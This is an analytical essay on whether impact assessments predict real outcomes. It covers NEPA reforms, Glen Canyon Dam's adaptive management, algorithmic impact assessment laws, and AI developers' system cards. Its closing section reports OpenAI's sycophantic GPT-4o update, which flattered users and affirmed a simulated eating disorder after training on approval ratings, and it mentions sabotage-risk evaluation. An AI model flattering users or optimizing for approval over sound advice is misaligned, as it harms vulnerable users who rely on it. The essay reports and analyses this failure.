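Including projects that never reach a court or even a full statement strengthens the reply. Gerrard (2009) argued in *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* that NEPA's central purpose is not to produce perfect documents, and described two ways it changes projects early. Some developers redesign a project so that it no longer needs a federal permit, which keeps it outside NEPA. Others reduce a project's effects until a shorter review is enough. For example, a company might move a planned warehouse off a wetland to avoid needing a permit to fill the wetland, or a highway agency might choose a narrower route and qualify for a finding of no significant impact.

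Adam Barker and Christopher Wood found a similar pattern in 1999, when they studied assessment in eight European Union countries. Assessment had changed most of the projects, mainly before the developer applied for permission, so comparing the application with the final decision would have missed most of the changes. A Dutch evaluation that Ortolano and Shepherd summarize found cases in which developers withdrew unsound projects, chose better sites or rewrote their plans. But more often, assessment came too late for that and only added mitigation.

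Early redesign does not require accurate predictions. Suppose a developer can keep a road out of a deer herd's winter range for $1 million and so avoid a full impact statement that would cost $3 million and take two years. The developer will move the road whether it would have killed 15 percent of the herd or 50 percent. The developer only needs to know that roads in winter range are bad for deer and that a full statement is expensive.

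But a redesign helps only if it does less harm than the original. Moving the road off the winter range may take it through the last habitat of a rare plant, and somebody then has to estimate both losses. A liner that a mining company adds to avoid a full impact statement doesn't protect the river if it leaks. Developers can also make a project look smaller by splitting it into pieces, though courts try to prevent this.

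The evidence that assessment improves projects is broad but weak. It consists largely of case studies and participants' judgments, such as Friesema and Culhane's estimate that agencies altered about half of the decisions they commented on. These studies rarely compare projects that were assessed with projects that weren't, so it is hard to tell whether developers changed their plans because of the assessment or for other reasons, such as saving money or solving engineering problems. There is also almost no record of the projects that developers never proposed because they feared a bad review.

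Like the courts, researchers have tended to judge assessment by its procedure. *From procedural to transformative* (Caro-Gonzalez, Nita and colleagues, 2023), a review of 280 publications on the effectiveness of assessment, notes that the vast majority of such studies examine whether officials followed good procedure, and that fewer examine whether assessment met its objectives or influenced decisions. A more convincing study would compare similar projects just above and just below the size at which a country requires an assessment. It is reasonable to believe that assessment often makes projects less harmful, but nobody yet knows by how much.

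### The reforms of 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court have all tried to make reviews shorter and faster. The page limits will force agencies to shorten the main text, but agencies can move material into appendices, which do not count toward the limits. If the limit had applied to the Utah railway's review, the board would have had to cut at least half of the main text but could have kept all the appendices. A shorter text may improve accuracy a little, because officials and auditors can find the predictions more easily.

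The two-year limit could make some predictions worse, because it leaves too little time to record a long baseline for a wild population unless someone started counting before the review.

When the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, it also removed rules about what an impact statement should contain. In the Sandy Butte case, the Supreme Court had based the duty to discuss mitigation partly on NEPA itself but "more expressly" on those regulations. The duty now depends on what judges infer from the act and on each agency's own procedures. The regulations did not require agencies to routinely compare past predictions with results, so withdrawing them removed little direct support for accuracy. But later auditors will have less to check if agencies write less about mitigation in their statements.

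Seven County has also reduced the legal risk of a less thorough review. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, notes that a court that finds a violation does not always have to cancel the approval. According to a commentary from the American College of Environmental Lawyers, agencies will prepare far fewer full impact statements. Kranz and Perls (2025) warn that agencies that use the ruling to sharply cut reviews and public comment may miss important effects and face more lawsuits.

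Permitting bills in Congress, such as the SPEED Act, have proposed similar changes. The 2026 bill that Waters described would narrow the range of effects that agencies must consider, making it safer for them to write less.

None of these changes directly rewards an agency for accurate forecasts, though they might help indirectly. Karkkainen argued that agencies avoid precise forecasts because opponents can attack them in court. If so, more deferential judges should make precise forecasts less risky. But an agency with less to fear from lawsuits could also write vague forecasts, which take less work.

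The reforms may also discourage the early redesign that Gerrard described. Developers change their plans partly because a full statement is slow, expensive and easy to challenge. If the road builder in the earlier example could get a full statement for $500,000 in one year, they would have little reason to spend $1 million avoiding the deer. A faster process could therefore save time on good projects and lead to worse designs for others, though nobody has measured either effect.

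Agencies are also starting to use AI language models in their reviews. In April 2025 the White House told agencies to use technology as fully as possible in environmental reviews. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has gathered tens of thousands of past NEPA documents and built tools that help staff search them and sort public comments. It has also studied how well language models can draft parts of new reviews.

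Such tools could save a lot of work and might catch an effect that a tired writer would forget. They could also make it easy to produce long appendices that nobody reads. But old impact statements contain predictions and very few results, so a model that relies on them can learn how agencies usually describe the risk to a trout stream, but not how many trout survived. Agencies would have to supply measurements from finished projects, which NEPA does not require them to collect.

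## Glen Canyon Dam and correction after the decision

Although NEPA does not require it, the US government has measured the effects of Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River for decades and has changed the dam's operation when a prediction failed. Ecologists call this adaptive management, which means treating a decision as an experiment.

### Planning for predictions that fail

The approach grew out of fisheries, according to the ecology blog Ecological Rants. Fishery managers often set a new catch limit each year, so they can correct mistakes quickly. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling, Bazykin and colleagues (1978) extended the idea to dams, forests and regional development. They wanted governments to stop treating assessment as a review of a plan whose main features the designers had already fixed.

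They argued mainly that nobody can foresee all, or even most, of a project's effects. They called attempts to eliminate uncertainty "delusory and often counterproductive". Longer surveys would not help much, because a list of the species at a site does not show how they would respond to a change. They proposed that ecologists, economists and managers design a policy together, then keep revising it after it takes effect.

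Managers repeat four basic steps. They state a hypothesis that measurements could contradict, such as "lower releases from this dam will keep sand in the river". They then act on it, monitor the river, and revise both the hypothesis and the releases if the sand disappears.

IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a summary of the book for managers, describes how to organize the work for a large project. About four core staff and 15 specialists build a computer model over three workshops in a year, and use it to find out which missing measurements matter most. The plan has to include the cost of monitoring and repairs from the start. The summary warns of what happened when engineers diverted the Santee River in South Carolina into Charleston Harbor. The diversion created a layer of stagnant salt water that trapped silt and made dredging more expensive. It also generated electricity, so reversing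 it was politically impractical.

Holling and colleagues set three conditions for learning by trial and error. Somebody must survive the error to learn from it, the error must not cause irreversible change, and the people in charge must be willing to start again. They thought large modern projects increasingly failed these conditions. Nobody can test a nuclear plant by running it until it is destroyed, and officials who have staked money and prestige on a project would rather patch it than abandon it.

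### The sand that was supposed to build up

The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, finished Glen Canyon Dam in 1963 and operates it today. The dam stands 25 kilometers upstream from Grand Canyon National Park and holds back Lake Powell, the country's second-largest reservoir, according to Grams, Schmidt and colleagues. Most of the river's sand now settles in the reservoir. The dam has cut the sediment supply at the park's upstream boundary by about 95 percent (*Grain-size evolution in suspended sediment and deposits* (2010)). Sandbars in the canyon provide campsites and shelter slow-moving water, and without new sand they wear away.

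Power production made the erosion worse. High Country News describes torrential releases in the mornings, when customers turned on their lights, and a trickle at night. In the Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992, Congress ordered the Interior Department to protect the park's resources and monitor the dam's effects over the long term.

Tributaries such as the Paria River still bring sand into the Colorado below the dam. The department's 1995 impact statement on the dam's operation predicted that this sand would build up on the riverbed during normal operation, and that an occasional flood from the dam could then lift it and leave it along the banks. The department released the first experimental flood in 1996.

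Later measurements contradicted the prediction. Topping and Rubin (2000), in *Colorado River sediment transport*, found that before the dam, sand accumulated in the upper canyon for nine months of an average year, when the flow was mostly below 200 to 300 cubic meters per second. High water from April to June then carried it away. Since the dam closed, most flows have been above that level, and they found no season in which much sand accumulated. Their estimates had wide margins of error, but Rubin, Topping and colleagues (2002), in *Recent sediment studies refute Glen Canyon Dam hypothesis*, still called the hypothesis false. Sand from tributaries typically left within weeks or months.

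Sand can disappear this quickly because a river's capacity to carry it rises much faster than its flow. If capacity rises with the cube of the flow, a river at 500 cubic meters per second would carry eight times as much sand as at 250, and could remove three months' accumulation in about 11 days.

The error mattered because a flood without new sand takes old sand from the riverbed. The 1996 flood scoured the lower parts of eddies, where the canyon stores much of its sand, according to a Bureau of Reclamation review (2026). Rubin and colleagues recommended testing floods soon after the Paria delivered a large load. The department did this in November 2004, and in 2012 it adopted a standing procedure for holding floods when there was enough new sand. The correction therefore took nine years, even with a monitoring program in place.

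Better timing also couldn't fix the largest loss of sand. In the late 1990s the river eroded about 12 million metric tons of sand from the canyon, and according to the review, that sand has not been fully replaced. In 1997 the flow stayed above about 520 cubic meters per second for 200 days, the second-longest such period since measurements began in 1921. Much of the erosion came from large releases meant to balance the water stored in Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the next big reservoir downstream. The researchers could improve the timing of a flood of a few days, but rules for sharing water among states determined the dam's annual release.

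### Warm water and a new predator

The dam also changed the river's temperature. The water had ranged from freezing in winter to 29°C in summer, according to Earth Magazine, but the dam released cold water from deep in the reservoir. Three of the canyon's eight native fish species have disappeared from the river below the dam. The humpback chub, a threatened minnow, survived.

Drought then reversed the temperature problem by warming the water below the dam. Smallmouth bass, which eat young chub, live near the warm surface of Lake Powell. As the reservoir falls, the surface gets closer to the dam's turbine intakes, and bass go through with the water. Pineda and Peterson (2026) report in *The river that supplies 40 million Americans is down to 23%* that about half survive, and that bass first turned up below the dam in 2022, when the water there was also unusually warm. The cold releases that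 had harmed native fish had also made it hard for bass to breed in the river.

In July 2024 the Bureau of Reclamation (2024) completed a supplement to its 2016 impact statement. The supplement allowed it to cool the river when bass might spawn, by mixing the turbine water with colder water from outlets about 100 feet lower. The bureau considers recommending these "cool mix" releases when the river's average daily temperature exceeds about 15.5°C for three days in a row.

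The bureau used the cool releases from July to November 2024 and for a shorter period in 2025, according to meeting notes from the Bureau of Reclamation (2025). Officials say the releases prevented bass from spawning in both years. This explanation is plausible because bass need warm water to spawn, although two years of results without a comparison river would normally be weak evidence. The first cool release came about two years after the bass were discovered, a much faster response than the correction to the floods.

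### The releases that did not happen

By 2025 the scientists knew when to release a flood and how to slow the bass, but the dam's managers often did neither. The last flood listed on the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam* page was in April 2023. Officials canceled a spring 2025 flood because of work on the dam and in the river (Coyote Gulch's *Feds won't flood the #GrandCanyon this spring* (2025)).

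That fall there was enough sand for another flood. In September, staff drafted a plan for a flood of about 1,130 cubic meters per second for 22 hours, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025). When two generating units went out of service, they changed the plan to about 930 cubic meters per second for 27 hours, with a possible date of November 12. The flood never took place, largely because of a lapse in government funding, according to the bureau.

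The summer of 2026 was a clearer test of the government's willingness to act. Lake Powell was 23 percent full after the worst snowpack on record. The bureau told interested groups that it would not release cool water that year, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns". The river below the dam was about 20.5°C and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The bureau planned to remove more bass by hand, alter the backwaters where they breed, and work on permanent changes to the dam. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided against releases for the canyon's ecology and recreation even though the river had met the scientific thresholds for them.

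The releases are expensive because the lower outlets have no turbines. In 2024 about 1.1 billion cubic meters of water bypassed the generators, and replacing the lost electricity cost $19 million. Pineda and Peterson report an estimate of about $25 million for 2026, roughly the total for the previous two years, which implies a cost of about $6 million in 2025. These figures do not include the cost of monitoring.

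Utilities and their customers have a reasonable complaint. One Utah utility said that a cool release in 2026 could cut the dam's generation by about half, when drought had already reduced it. Stopping wind turbines for vultures at Tarifa cost little by comparison. At Glen Canyon, a low reservoir lets more bass through and warms the river, so native fish most need cool releases in the years when the dam has less electricity to give up.

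### Monitoring without the power to act

Critics of adaptive management worry that an agency will keep measuring a harm and do nothing about it. Glen Canyon is a good example of this risk. The committee that oversees the program can only advise the interior secretary, according to a meeting packet from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026). When the temperature reaches the threshold, the bureau must consider a release but does not have to make one.

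This difference is now at issue in a lawsuit. In August 2026 the government adopted new rules for operating the Colorado's two largest reservoirs from 2027 through 2036. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, sued on December 2. Newsday's *Lawsuit challenges new Colorado River rules* (2026) reports the group's claim that the US Fish and Wildlife Service counted on measures such as cool releases when it concluded that the dam would not put the fish at risk of extinction. The service had called cool releases the only measure proven to limit bass reproduction, but according to the complaint it did not require the bureau to use them, only to monitor the fish and report how many were harmed.

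One reply is to make the trigger binding. An invented rule of this kind might read:

> If the average daily temperature at the gauge below the dam exceeds 15.5°C for three days in a row, the operator must begin cool releases within seven days and continue until the average stays below 15.5°C for two weeks. The secretary may suspend a release only by publishing the reasons and naming another measure that will prevent spawning.

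This version specifies the measurement, the action, the deadline and who can make an exception. It also needs a source of money, because if power customers have to pay, the rule will meet the same resistance every summer.

A binding temperature trigger can still be a mistake, because temperature is only a proxy for the harm. A warm river with no bass in it would not justify giving up $25 million of electricity. The Colorado River Energy Distributors Association, which represents the dam's power customers, asked what repair work would consistently cost more than $20 million to $30 million a year. A $25 million release that lowered the chance of bass becoming established by 10 percentage points would be worthwhile only if the lasting damage would amount to at least $250 million. Judging whether it would requires putting a value on the chub, but officials could settle that value when they write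 the rule instead of reconsidering it during each emergency.

### Delay and damage that no one can undo

A promise to adapt can also let officials put off a harder choice. Minutes from the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) record the view that the 2024 releases had "bought time to develop mid- and long-term strategies" against invasive fish. A year later, permanent changes to the dam were still in development. Ten years of cool releases at $25 million a year would cost $250 million, so even a costly barrier that kept bass out of the turbines might save money. The new reservoir rules also leave many decisions for later. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced detailed guidelines for only two years, with a broad range of options for writing the later ones. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit argue that the bureau never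 seriously considered modifying, bypassing or decommissioning the dam.

Defenders can fairly answer that nobody knows how much water the river will carry in 2034, and that a fixed ten-year plan could be worse. Two years is also a short time to redesign part of a very large dam. Delay is useful if officials work on the permanent solution while they keep using the temporary one. But in 2026 the bureau gave up the temporary solution before the permanent one was ready.

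The hardest cases for adaptive management are harms that no later action can repair. The Bureau of Reclamation's *‘Cool Mix’ flows resume at Glen Canyon Dam* warns that if bass become established below the dam, controlling them would be difficult, expensive and probably unsuccessful. An experiment that skips a release for one summer may therefore fail Holling's second condition. Waiting for proof that the chub are declining would be worse, because by then the bass could be too numerous to remove.

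Adaptive management can reduce this problem if managers act on early signs. The temperature threshold is well chosen because it gives a warning before the bass spawn. Managers can also try a change on a small scale first, or choose a design they can reverse. None of this helps with a decision that does all its damage at once, because officials then have only the forecast.

### Legal duties to follow up

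Some governments require more than the United States does. The European Union's 2014 directive on environmental assessment (2014/52/EU) requires member countries to ensure that developers carry out their promised mitigation and to set procedures for monitoring significant harmful effects. The monitoring must be proportionate to the project's size and likely effects. According to the preamble, monitoring should make it possible to repair unforeseen harm, but the binding articles set no threshold at which a developer must act.

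Canada comes closer to requiring prediction audits. Its Impact Assessment Act of 2019 defines a follow-up program as a program for verifying the accuracy of the assessment and determining whether the mitigation works. When the government allows a project under the act, the conditions must include such a program, but they include an adaptive management plan only if the minister considers one appropriate.

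The International Association for Impact Assessment publishes 15 voluntary principles for follow-up. In *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles*, Morrison-Saunders and Arts (2024) say that the developer should normally pay for follow-up and that it should continue until the project closes. They say adaptive management is deliberate and based on systematic monitoring, unlike learning from mistakes as they happen. Checking the accuracy of predictions is only one of many purposes they list, so a program could follow the principles without doing it.

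Evidence on compliance is thin and mostly discouraging. *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, by Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, notes that developers and regulators are often criticized for neglecting follow-up of individual projects. Academics have done many audits, but outside the legal process and with no agreed method. Pinto and colleagues turned an earlier version of the principles into 24 questions and tried them on a marina under construction in Australia. They could describe its follow-up briefly from public documents, but would have needed interviews to judge more firmly who was responsible for what. In Finland, follow-up of new roads was weak even though the law required monitoring. Those road projects began before the 2014 directive, so they can't show whether the newer European duty has worked better.

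## Laws that require impact assessments and audits of AI systems

Lawmakers have borrowed impact assessment to govern automated decisions, such as which visa applications get quick approval and which job applicants get an interview. An algorithmic impact assessment is a required review of an automated decision system's likely effects before an organization uses it. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed one for public agencies and compared it to an environmental impact assessment. Canada's federal government introduced a version in 2019, and New York City passed a related law on hiring tools in 2021.

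### What scholars took from environmental assessment

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argued that impact assessment suits AI for much the same reason it suited dams and highways. The public knows little about the effects, and the organization that knows most has little reason to investigate them. An assessment is meant to make designers think about harm while they can still change the system, and to leave a record that helps officials write better rules later.

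Selbst expected companies to undermine the first goal. American courts had turned NEPA into a set of procedures, and a company that has to follow a procedure tends to reinterpret it in terms of lawsuits and profit. It may then hire an ethics officer and fill in checklists without changing the product. Selbst recommended that the law require some minimum results, defined concretely enough for a judge to enforce. The second goal is easier to reach because it needs only partial compliance. Regulators still learn something if half the companies honestly explain how they chose their data.

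Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, were concerned about what assessors measure. Assessors usually measure an "impact" that stands in for the harm itself, as a pollutant level stands in for illness. In 2018 a consulting firm assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the company of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee. The assessment found an effect on the right to security, because Facebook might not remove accounts that incited violence, but did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook also decided which findings to act on. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment makes an organization accountable only if someone outside the organization can demand changes.

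### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. A department must publish an assessment before it puts such a system into use. The assessment is a questionnaire, and the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the points work:

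| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the decision | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Project, system, algorithm and type of decision | 29 | 62 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| **Mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

Suppose a department's answers about a planned system for sorting benefit claims add up to 90 risk points. That is 53 percent of the maximum, which puts the system in Level III, "high impact" (51 to 75 percent). If the department also earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15 percent from the risk score. The score then falls to 76.5, or 45 percent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact". If the department earned one mitigation point fewer, the system would stay at Level III and face stricter requirements, including for peer review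 and human involvement. American agencies do something similar when they promise enough mitigation to justify a finding of no significant impact.

The instructions tell departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for a mitigation question, but for a risk question it means a department that knows less about its system gets a lower estimate of the danger.

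The level is also a poor measure of harm, because much of the score depends on other things, especially data handling. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 questions about effects, and no other points, would score 31 percent and fall in Level II, though no real system is likely to have that profile. The definition of Level II contains no number or date, so almost no later result could contradict it.

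Selbst criticized an earlier version of the questionnaire for relying on closed questions. A department could report that it used several sources of data without explaining why. The Canadian government has since added more detailed questions and more space for explanations, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

### How many systems Canada has assessed

Departments were slow to start submitting assessments. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) reported only one as of February 2021, from the Treasury Board itself. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) counted 22 by August 2024. The government's first register of AI systems, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems.

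The gap between 22 and 409 overstates how many systems departments failed to assess. The register includes systems that departments are only exploring, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) that 86 percent of the systems serve internal purposes, which leaves about 57. Some of those 57 probably make no decisions about people, though some of the internal systems may help make such decisions. Older systems also had a later deadline, June 24, 2026, according to *SCITUS* (2026). Departments may still have failed to assess some systems, but these counts don't show how many.

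### A visa system and the forecast it lacked

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared one Canadian assessment with the experience of the people affected. The immigration department uses a system to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically find some applicants eligible. Officers still make all final decisions, including every refusal. The department rated the system Level II and judged it to have "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions called for a long answer.

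On Reddit, applicants described visa delays and refusals that affected jobs and families. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but an earlier application for them had failed. These posts show that visa decisions matter a great deal, but not that the sorting system caused any delay or refusal. The sample is also small and self-selected. Only about 5 percent of the 3,227 posts collected were specifically about visitor visas.

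A more useful assessment could have included a forecast like this invented one:

> In the system's first year, officers will recheck a random sample of 1,000 automatic approvals without knowing how the system sorted them, and will find no more than 20 applicants ineligible. The median wait for all other applications will be no more than five days longer than in the year before.

The first sentence tests the system's accuracy, and the second tests for a side effect. Speeding up simple applications could leave complicated ones waiting longer, or it could free officers to handle them sooner, so the department would need to measure the wait.

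Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes, report on how well a system works, and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system changes. NEPA requires less. An agency must update its impact statement if a project changes substantially while the agency still has action to take, but it has no general duty to monitor the results. Unlike Canada's environmental law, though, the directive does not tell departments to compare outcomes with their original answers. Das and colleagues' comparison with Reddit posts is the closest thing to a prediction audit in this research, but it only loosely resembles one.

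### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a measurement of bias rather than a forecast. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30 and 21 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.70. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

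The choice of data can change an audit's result. Employers may leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the omission, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Suppose the tool selected 30 of 250 women in the first quarter and 180 of 750 in the rest of the year, while the rate for men stayed at 30 percent. Leaving out the first quarter raises the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's from 0.70 to 0.80.

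In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (5 percent) and 13 notices to candidates (3 percent). The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided its tool isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which.

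An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason not to publish it, since the figure could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from the tools with the best results.

The city did not do much better than the students. In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose using AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Complaints were a weak substitute for inspections because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them.

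DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Lawyers and consultants warned employers to expect stricter enforcement in 2026, but they sell help with compliance, and their warnings don't show that enforcement has improved.

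### The European Union and Colorado

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before using a high-risk system, they must describe the people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and the planned response if harm occurs. They must then notify a regulator. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to December 2027, so it will be years before anyone can check many of these assessments against results.

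Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required yearly impact assessments from organizations using AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. The state replaced that law on May 14, 2026, before the requirement took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the impact assessments and relies on notices, explanations and human review of decisions.

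Enforcement may be lenient at first, because the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to the US Chamber of Commerce's letter *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The Chamber wants at least a year's delay and complains that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because the AI company xAI had sued over the earlier law.

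### Whether these laws repeat NEPA's turn to procedure

| Law | Does it require a testable prediction? | Does it require a later comparison with that prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | No, a score and an impact level | No, but departments must monitor outcomes |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No, a measurement of past selections | No, but employers need a new audit each year |
| EU AI Act, rights assessment | No, a description of risks | No, but users must update it when facts change |
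| Colorado's 2026 law | No | No |

All four laws mainly require organizations to produce documents or follow steps, so an organization can comply even if its system does more harm than expected. A separate part of the EU's AI Act comes closest to an exception. It requires developers of high-risk systems to state how accurate the systems are and monitor them after sale, which could reveal a false accuracy claim but would not test what a system's user predicted about people's rights.

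Unlike NEPA, which court rulings made procedural, the AI laws were largely procedural from the start, and the documents they require tend to be short or missing. The AI laws also leave out much of what made NEPA useful despite its poor forecasts. For decades, federal rules made American agencies publish a draft statement and answer comments while they could still change the project. Several agencies dropped the requirement for a draft after the White House withdrew those rules in 2025. Canadian departments publish only the final assessment, and New York employers don't have to consult job applicants.

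*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) draws on Friesema and Culhane's 1976 article to argue that impact statements became justifications for projects. But Friesema and Culhane also thought that outside comments often changed agencies' decisions. An AI law that requires impact statements but not outside comments may lose that benefit.

Defenders of disclosure reasonably argue that regulators can't set a sensible limit on errors in visa sorting or hiring until they know which systems exist and how they work. Selbst thinks honest explanations would help regulators write such limits later, even if many companies comply badly. Moss, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up*, add that lawmakers don't need to become technical experts, because an assessment can bring in specialists and affected communities, as assessments under NEPA did.

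Disclosure can also change products. Metcalf and colleagues describe how the researcher Joy Buolamwini published the error rates of several companies' facial analysis systems, which were least accurate for women with darker skin. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji ran another test a year later, the systems from the first test were significantly less biased than those tested for the first time. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose which systems to test, published the error rates and tested again. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies to it, and under Canada's directive, the published result may not include an error rate.

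Two small changes would make disclosure more useful. Laws could require employers to file a statement even when they use no covered tool, so that failing to file would clearly be a violation. They could also require departments to predict a few error rates and waiting times, then publish the actual figures a year later. Checking these predictions should usually cost less than monitoring trout populations, because an automated system can record every decision it makes.

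Some errors would remain hidden. An employer can see how well the people it hired are doing, but not how the applicants its tool rejected would have done, just as auditors can't measure the effects of a dam that nobody built. The employer could get some of that evidence by interviewing a random sample of the rejected applicants and hiring the best of them.

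## AI developers' assessments before release, compared with what followed

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assess each new model before releasing it. They can check these assessments more easily than a dam builder can, because they can sample and count recorded conversations with the model. But most of what they publish before a release does not predict how the model will behave in use.

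### What developers test and what they predict

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its pre-release checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Capability tests measure how well a model does mathematics, writes code and holds a conversation. Misuse tests check whether a malicious user could get harmful help from it, including, for the most advanced models, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Behavior tests look for faults such as deception or invented facts. Experts also spend time talking to the model, and a small number of users try it before everyone else.

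For major releases, the developer publishes its assessment results in a system card, the nearest equivalent to an environmental impact statement. For example, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers disallowed content, attempts to trick the model, invented facts, health and deception.

Most of the numbers in a system card measure how often the model failed on a fixed set of prompts, rather than forecast how often it will fail after release. The developer may have chosen those prompts because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.4 card that the error rates on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use.

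In later figures from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 never helped with nonviolent crime on the difficult prompts, but it did so in about 11 of every 100,000 replies in real use. Failure rates in testing and in real use can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the rate in real use fell by almost half.

Other statements are predictions but are too vague to test. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the risk of two of its models contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage was "very low but not negligible", according to a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). If no catastrophe follows, that will be consistent with almost any probability Anthropic could have meant.

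When developers decide to release a model, they also rely on an unwritten prediction that nothing important will go wrong outside the tests. OpenAI made such a prediction in April 2025, and it was wrong.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT's affirmations included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

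OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new version generally looked good. The users who tried it early seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

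Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective doubts. It released the update because early users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial with early users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its advice is good. The bird counts at Tarifa had a similar weakness, since assessors used something easy to measure as a substitute for the harm.

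OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. This makes it hard to judge how much weight the testers' unease deserved in this case, even though it looks like a clear warning in hindsight.

OpenAI had not predicted how sycophantic the model would be, so an auditor who checked only written predictions would have found no error. The closest OpenAI came to a forecast was expecting the update to be "fairly subtle", which is why it did not announce the update in advance.

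OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It watched the early results for two days, then changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A model, like a wind turbine, is easy to stop, but OpenAI could not take back the advice the model had already given.

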